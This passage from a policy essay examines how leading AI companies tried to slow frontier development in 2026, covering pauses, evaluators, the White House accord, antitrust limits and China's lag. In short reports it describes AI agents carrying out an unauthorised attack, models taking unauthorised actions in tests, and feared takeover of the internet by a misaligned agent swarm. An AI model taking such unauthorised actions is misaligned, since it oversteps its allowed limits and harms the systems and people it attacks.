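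A pause of this kind can last only as long as the lead. If two companies with the same policy are two months apart, the leader waits two months at most. Once the other company has caught up, neither has to stop, however dangerous their models have become. If each had instead promised to pause for as long as the other did, the pause could last until the safety work was finished.

Anthropic moved towards this second kind of promise in June, when it raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause (Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, calls this "a pledge that never has to be kept", because at least one rival will always refuse. That is a fair description if only one company makes the conditional promise, but the promise becomes a real constraint once the others make it too and each can check on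 the rest.

In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. *Pacing the Frontier* says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies within hours.

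The letter asked for a way to slow AI development but did not ask anyone to slow down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes how much the signatories disagreed. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms without waiting for the government.

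The first actual slowdowns came after accidents. OpenAI's agents carried out their unauthorised attack in July, and Anthropic found that its own models had taken unauthorised actions during tests. Both companies then paused some training. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither company was stopping altogether. Each chose its own terms, and neither made its pause depend on what the other did.

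### Amodei's three steps and who matched them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the July attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

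He proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democracies would seek an agreement with authoritarian governments.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Its evaluators would have desks, badges and company computers, and could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's approval. The company could remove sensitive information but not findings that were merely unflattering. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) points out that this lets others check what Anthropic does but doesn't slow it down. The step still helps a coalition, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model a pacing agreement is easier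 to sustain when rivals learn of a breach sooner.

Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk, who heads SpaceXAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that companies needed to control the pace of frontier AI development. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work.

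Altman was the only one of the three to match Anthropic's commitment to evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk added that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. A company that withheld capabilities while continuing its research would still be racing.

Altman soon said that OpenAI now also writes a safety case before any large reinforcement learning run that it expects to make a model much more capable. A safety case is an explicit argument that the run is safe. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports that he told other companies to do what they could without waiting for legislation. In September, OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at what it called a "real competitive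 cost".

### The refusals and the White House accord

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), even though Meta's chief AI scientist had signed the July letter. President Trump also refused. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The same essay reports that the Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to preserve American dominance.

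On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

The accord brought in Meta, which had rejected a slowdown, by requiring much less, since a company can satisfy an auditor and keep developing at full speed. Nordhaus's climate club faced the same choice between many members with a modest rule and few with a demanding one. The accord also had no penalty for leaving, so it gave no company a reason to accept a stricter rule later.

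### What Anthropic did and what it wanted from others

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) proposed five principles for American law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improving AI, and pacing. Amodei still considered a complete pause neither feasible nor desirable. He also announced measures that Anthropic was taking alone. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期* (2026) and Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* describe these measures.

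| Subject | Anthropic's own measure | What Amodei wants the law to require |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Assessment by METR | Employee-like access at every leading company |
| Starting to train a model | One delay of at least six weeks | A risk assessment, and an authority that can block training |
| Using a new model to build the next | A 14-day wait | A wait of about 60 to 90 days, which an agency can extend |
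| Release | A pause in general release of new frontier models | Independent tests, and an authority that can block release |

Anthropic delayed training its next model, moving the start of work from November to January, while smaller research projects continued. It used the time to move more staff to safety and security, and said it had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It said no incident had prompted the delay, which makes this the clearest case of a company slowing down before something went wrong.

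Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Such small leads also limit how often Anthropic can delay. If it were three months ahead, two six-week delays would use up its lead, and the policy it adopted in February would not require a third.

Outsiders also had little way to confirm the delay. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough. On 26 October, Anthropic had already disclosed in its share prospectus a delay of more than a month, which it presented as a safety measure after its shares began trading. But the post concludes that the company probably did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus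 carries legal risk.

Embedded evaluators could settle such doubts by checking the dates and seeing what a new model is doing during the 14 days. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his newsletter, thezvi, that the companies have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, reports that sceptics question METR's independence because of its financial and personal ties to Anthropic. These ties matter because a rival deciding whether to slow down also has to trust the evaluator.

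### How much a waiting period would slow progress

Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. The wait gives people time to study a new model before it helps build its successor. If each model does all the work of building the next one and can't start until the wait ends, the number of new models per year is 365 divided by the sum of the development time and the wait, in days.

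| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 a year | 2.7 a year | 1.7 a year |
| 30 days | 12.2 a year | 8.3 a year | 3.0 a year |
| 5 days | 73 a year | 19 a year | 3.8 a year |

Anthropic's 14-day wait would make little difference at the slowest of these development speeds. It would matter much more if AI cut development to a few days, but it would still allow 19 new models a year. A 90-day wait would allow no more than about four, however fast the AI worked.

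The actual effect would be smaller, since people and older models could keep working on the successor during the wait. Anthropic also exempts safety and security research, and for now it decides which research counts. Still, the measure targets a real source of speed. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

### OpenAI's limit on intelligence

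Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They called for limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, and for raising the limits as safety methods and human abilities improved. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each new threshold. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control of the future, and wants every leading company to be willing to promise the same.

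OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards. The same uncertainty makes cooperation difficult in a stag hunt, where cooperating is the best choice only if the others cooperate too. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* adds that common standards are meant to keep careful developers from losing ground to careless ones.

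OpenAI suggested perplexity as a common yardstick, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower figure means better prediction. For example, a model that typically gives each correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. OpenAI committed to publishing its own figures, although they could help competitors.

Different companies' perplexity figures are hard to compare because their models can split words differently. Suppose one model reads a word whole and gives it a probability of 1/16, so its perplexity is 16. Another reads the word as two fragments and gives each a probability of 1/4, so its perplexity is 4. The two models predicted the word equally well, because 1/4 times 1/4 is 1/16.

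OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this difficulty, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. He also said that perplexity misses gains from methods such as step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a limit based on perplexity while its models became much more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't measure.

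Diario TI adds that OpenAI did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. Under Amodei's plan, a public authority would have the power to inspect and block, although Congress would have to create that power. OpenAI's plan could start sooner because companies could adopt it themselves, but competition law makes that harder.

### The antitrust problem

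American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that limit what they sell. Courts treat some, such as price-fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. They judge others under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

A company can lawfully decide to delay its own model, but it takes a legal risk if it offers a rival a deal in which both wait. An agreement among the leading companies to hold back better products could look like a cartel, even if all of them sincerely feared a catastrophe. Antitrust law therefore discourages companies from making the conditional promises that would turn separate pauses into a coalition.

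*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes fears inside AI companies that safety work with competitors might attract regulators, and notes that Anthropic had asked for guidance on what was permissible. An earlier scheme, which Alaga and Schuett proposed in *Coordinated pausing*, shows why the fear is reasonable. Under this scheme, a developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause, and its competitors would also pause once they heard of it.

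Amodei wants the government to grant an exemption so that companies can discuss limits on pace. Lawfare describes other remedies. Congress could protect safety collaboration as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could also announce that they would judge sincere safety research under the rule of reason.

Official guidance might not be enough to protect an agreement to slow down, because private parties can sue too. Courts have also been unsympathetic to the argument that competition is unsafe. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from shoddy work. A statute would give companies much firmer protection.

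Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse". Altman's position gives them some support, since he thinks companies can admit auditors and write safety cases without an exemption. But each company can take those measures alone. A joint limit on pace needs either an exemption or a law that imposes the limit on everyone, and with such a law the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

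### Does pacing protect the leaders?

David Sacks, who has advised the Trump White House on AI, calls the companies' proposals regulatory capture, an attempt to shape public rules for private gain. He made the same charge against Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark in 2025. After Amodei's September essay, he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He and the investor Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead.

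Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, adds that companies that can afford large legal teams would end up writing the rules. He also complains that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would control it.

The companies have money at stake. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November. Amodei's second essay came 11 days later. The investor Gavin Baker thinks Amodei is sincere but that his proposals would also benefit Anthropic. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, also judged that Clark and Amodei weren't faking their fears. Even a sincere proposal can protect the company that makes it, so the proposers' motives matter less than the effects of the rules.

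Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a start-up, and a new rule halves the leader's speed. The start-up never catches up if the rule also halves its speed, but it catches up after 12 months if the rule applies only to the leader. Amodei's principles cover companies at or near the frontier, so the start-up would gain on the leader until it came close enough to be covered too. The accusation that the principles protect leaders from competition is therefore strongest for a challenger that has almost caught up.

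Some of Amodei's other proposals are hard to explain as self-protection. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress in most areas, and companies to stay liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they followed every safety rule. A company seeking to avoid competition and lawsuits would more likely ask for the opposite. Anthropic and OpenAI have also partly met Sacks's dare by pausing some of their own work.

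### How fast China would go if America slowed down

Amodei worries most that Chinese developers would keep going. In September he wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because if they slowed more, projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party would pull ahead. In the simplest version of this fear, neither country's progress affects the other's. If the United States then slowed to half speed while China continued at full speed, a seven-month lead would disappear in 14 months.

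ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology, argues that China's speed depends partly on America's. It compares Chinese companies to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to avoid the wind. The companies copy techniques that American companies have already proven and buy training data more cheaply once it is a few months old. They also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a better one.

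Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. The true gap may be about two months longer, because American companies often delay releasing their best models. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that the leading American companies have 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones. It calculates that this should put the American companies about 13 months ahead, and that distillation lets China close about half of that gap. ChinaTalk concludes that China is six or seven months behind, and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work.

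In ChinaTalk's first scenario, American companies face limits on what they can use, such as their compute or AI that automates research. Each step in capability requires multiplying compute, so giving up some compute shortens the lead less than one might expect. If a 16-fold compute advantage, which is four doublings, gives a 13-month lead, each doubling adds about 3.3 months.

| Share of their compute that American companies keep | Advantage over China | Lead if China can't follow | Lead if following recovers half |
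|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16 times | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 50% | 8 times | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 25% | 4 times | 6.5 months | 3.3 months |

American companies could give up half their compute and keep three quarters of their lead. This fits ChinaTalk's judgement that such limits would lose them a chunk of the lead but probably not all of it. If following American work always saved China 6.5 months, however small the gap, cutting American compute to a quarter would erase the lead. That assumption is probably too pessimistic, since a company that has nearly caught up has little left to copy.

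A ban on automated research could slow American companies more than a limit on compute would. If AI roughly doubles the speed of American research, as METR's finding about Anthropic suggests, giving it up would halve that speed, as in the half-speed example. Chinese companies would then catch up unless they also slowed down. But once they drew level, they would no longer have American research to follow, and they would still have much less compute. Those who expect China to overtake the United States have to explain how it would keep up its speed after that point.

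In the second scenario, American companies keep building but hold each new model back for longer while they test it. Suppose Chinese companies normally match a model seven months after its release, or 13 months after its completion if they have to work alone. If an American company releases a model as soon as it is complete, Chinese companies match it seven months later. If the American company waits six months, they match it 13 months after completion. Waiting longer than that doesn't delay them further, because they would match the model by themselves in 13 months anyway.

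ChinaTalk doesn't count this second scenario as pacing, because capabilities inside the companies grow as fast as before. The scenario could protect the public from a model that isn't ready, but not from one that escapes during development. A thief who copies a secret model's weights can also use it before its release.

The estimates are based on little evidence, and the situation is changing. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent, but it expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign proxies. Hiding a model's reasoning also protects its programming ability less, because customers can still see the code it writes and the tools it uses.

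China appears to have copied most in programming, and to be closest to the American frontier there. Programming is also the skill that AI systems most need to speed up AI research. So even if China lags by seven months on average, its lag could be much smaller in the area that matters most to a race.

Chinese start-ups made most of the best open-weight models, which anyone in the world can download and run, so Epoch AI's seven-month figure for China's lag is also roughly how far the best open-weight models trail the frontier. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them. If a system becomes dangerous at a certain level of capability, a coalition of American companies may have less than a year after reaching that level before everyone with enough chips can run something similar.

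A slowdown by the United States alone could gain some of the time Amodei wants, but probably not all of it. The estimated American lead is long enough for a slowdown of several months. An extra year would require a lead close to the 13 or 14 months that ChinaTalk expects if China couldn't follow American work, and two years would require a longer one. ChinaTalk thinks its analysis strengthens the case for American regulation without a deal with China, and AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* also suggests that it may be good to start with the United States. For a longer slowdown, the United States would have to get China to join or greatly extend its lead.

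### What was missing in December

Some conditions for a coalition were in place. Only a few companies could build the most advanced systems, and the heads of four of them had publicly supported pacing. Anthropic and OpenAI had shown they would accept some commercial loss. Outsiders were far enough behind to allow a short slowdown without an agreement with Beijing.

The companies still had no common rule. Anthropic measured its restraint in days, while OpenAI had proposed thresholds but hadn't set them. Evaluators had started work but lacked the access they would need to reassure a rival. The US and China had begun a dialogue on AI, though it had produced no limit on development.

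There was also no penalty for defecting. According to Freedom Bunker, Google released four new Gemini models between mid-October and 18 November, while Anthropic was preparing to delay its next one. Google had broken no promise, since Hassabis had endorsed only a general direction. But a company that delays for six weeks while a rival continues loses time to the rival and cannot make it delay too.

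Amodei hopes that reputation can replace a penalty. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices. This probably works for measures that a company would rather adopt than lose a good researcher, but slowing down would mean giving up far more. Mowshowitz objects that a company that stays at the frontier to set an example also encourages others to race.

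Amodei himself says that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. A law could set a common rule, require inspections and penalize companies that break the rule, and it would remove the antitrust problem. It would need the support of a president who had rejected a slowdown, or enough votes in Congress to override his veto.
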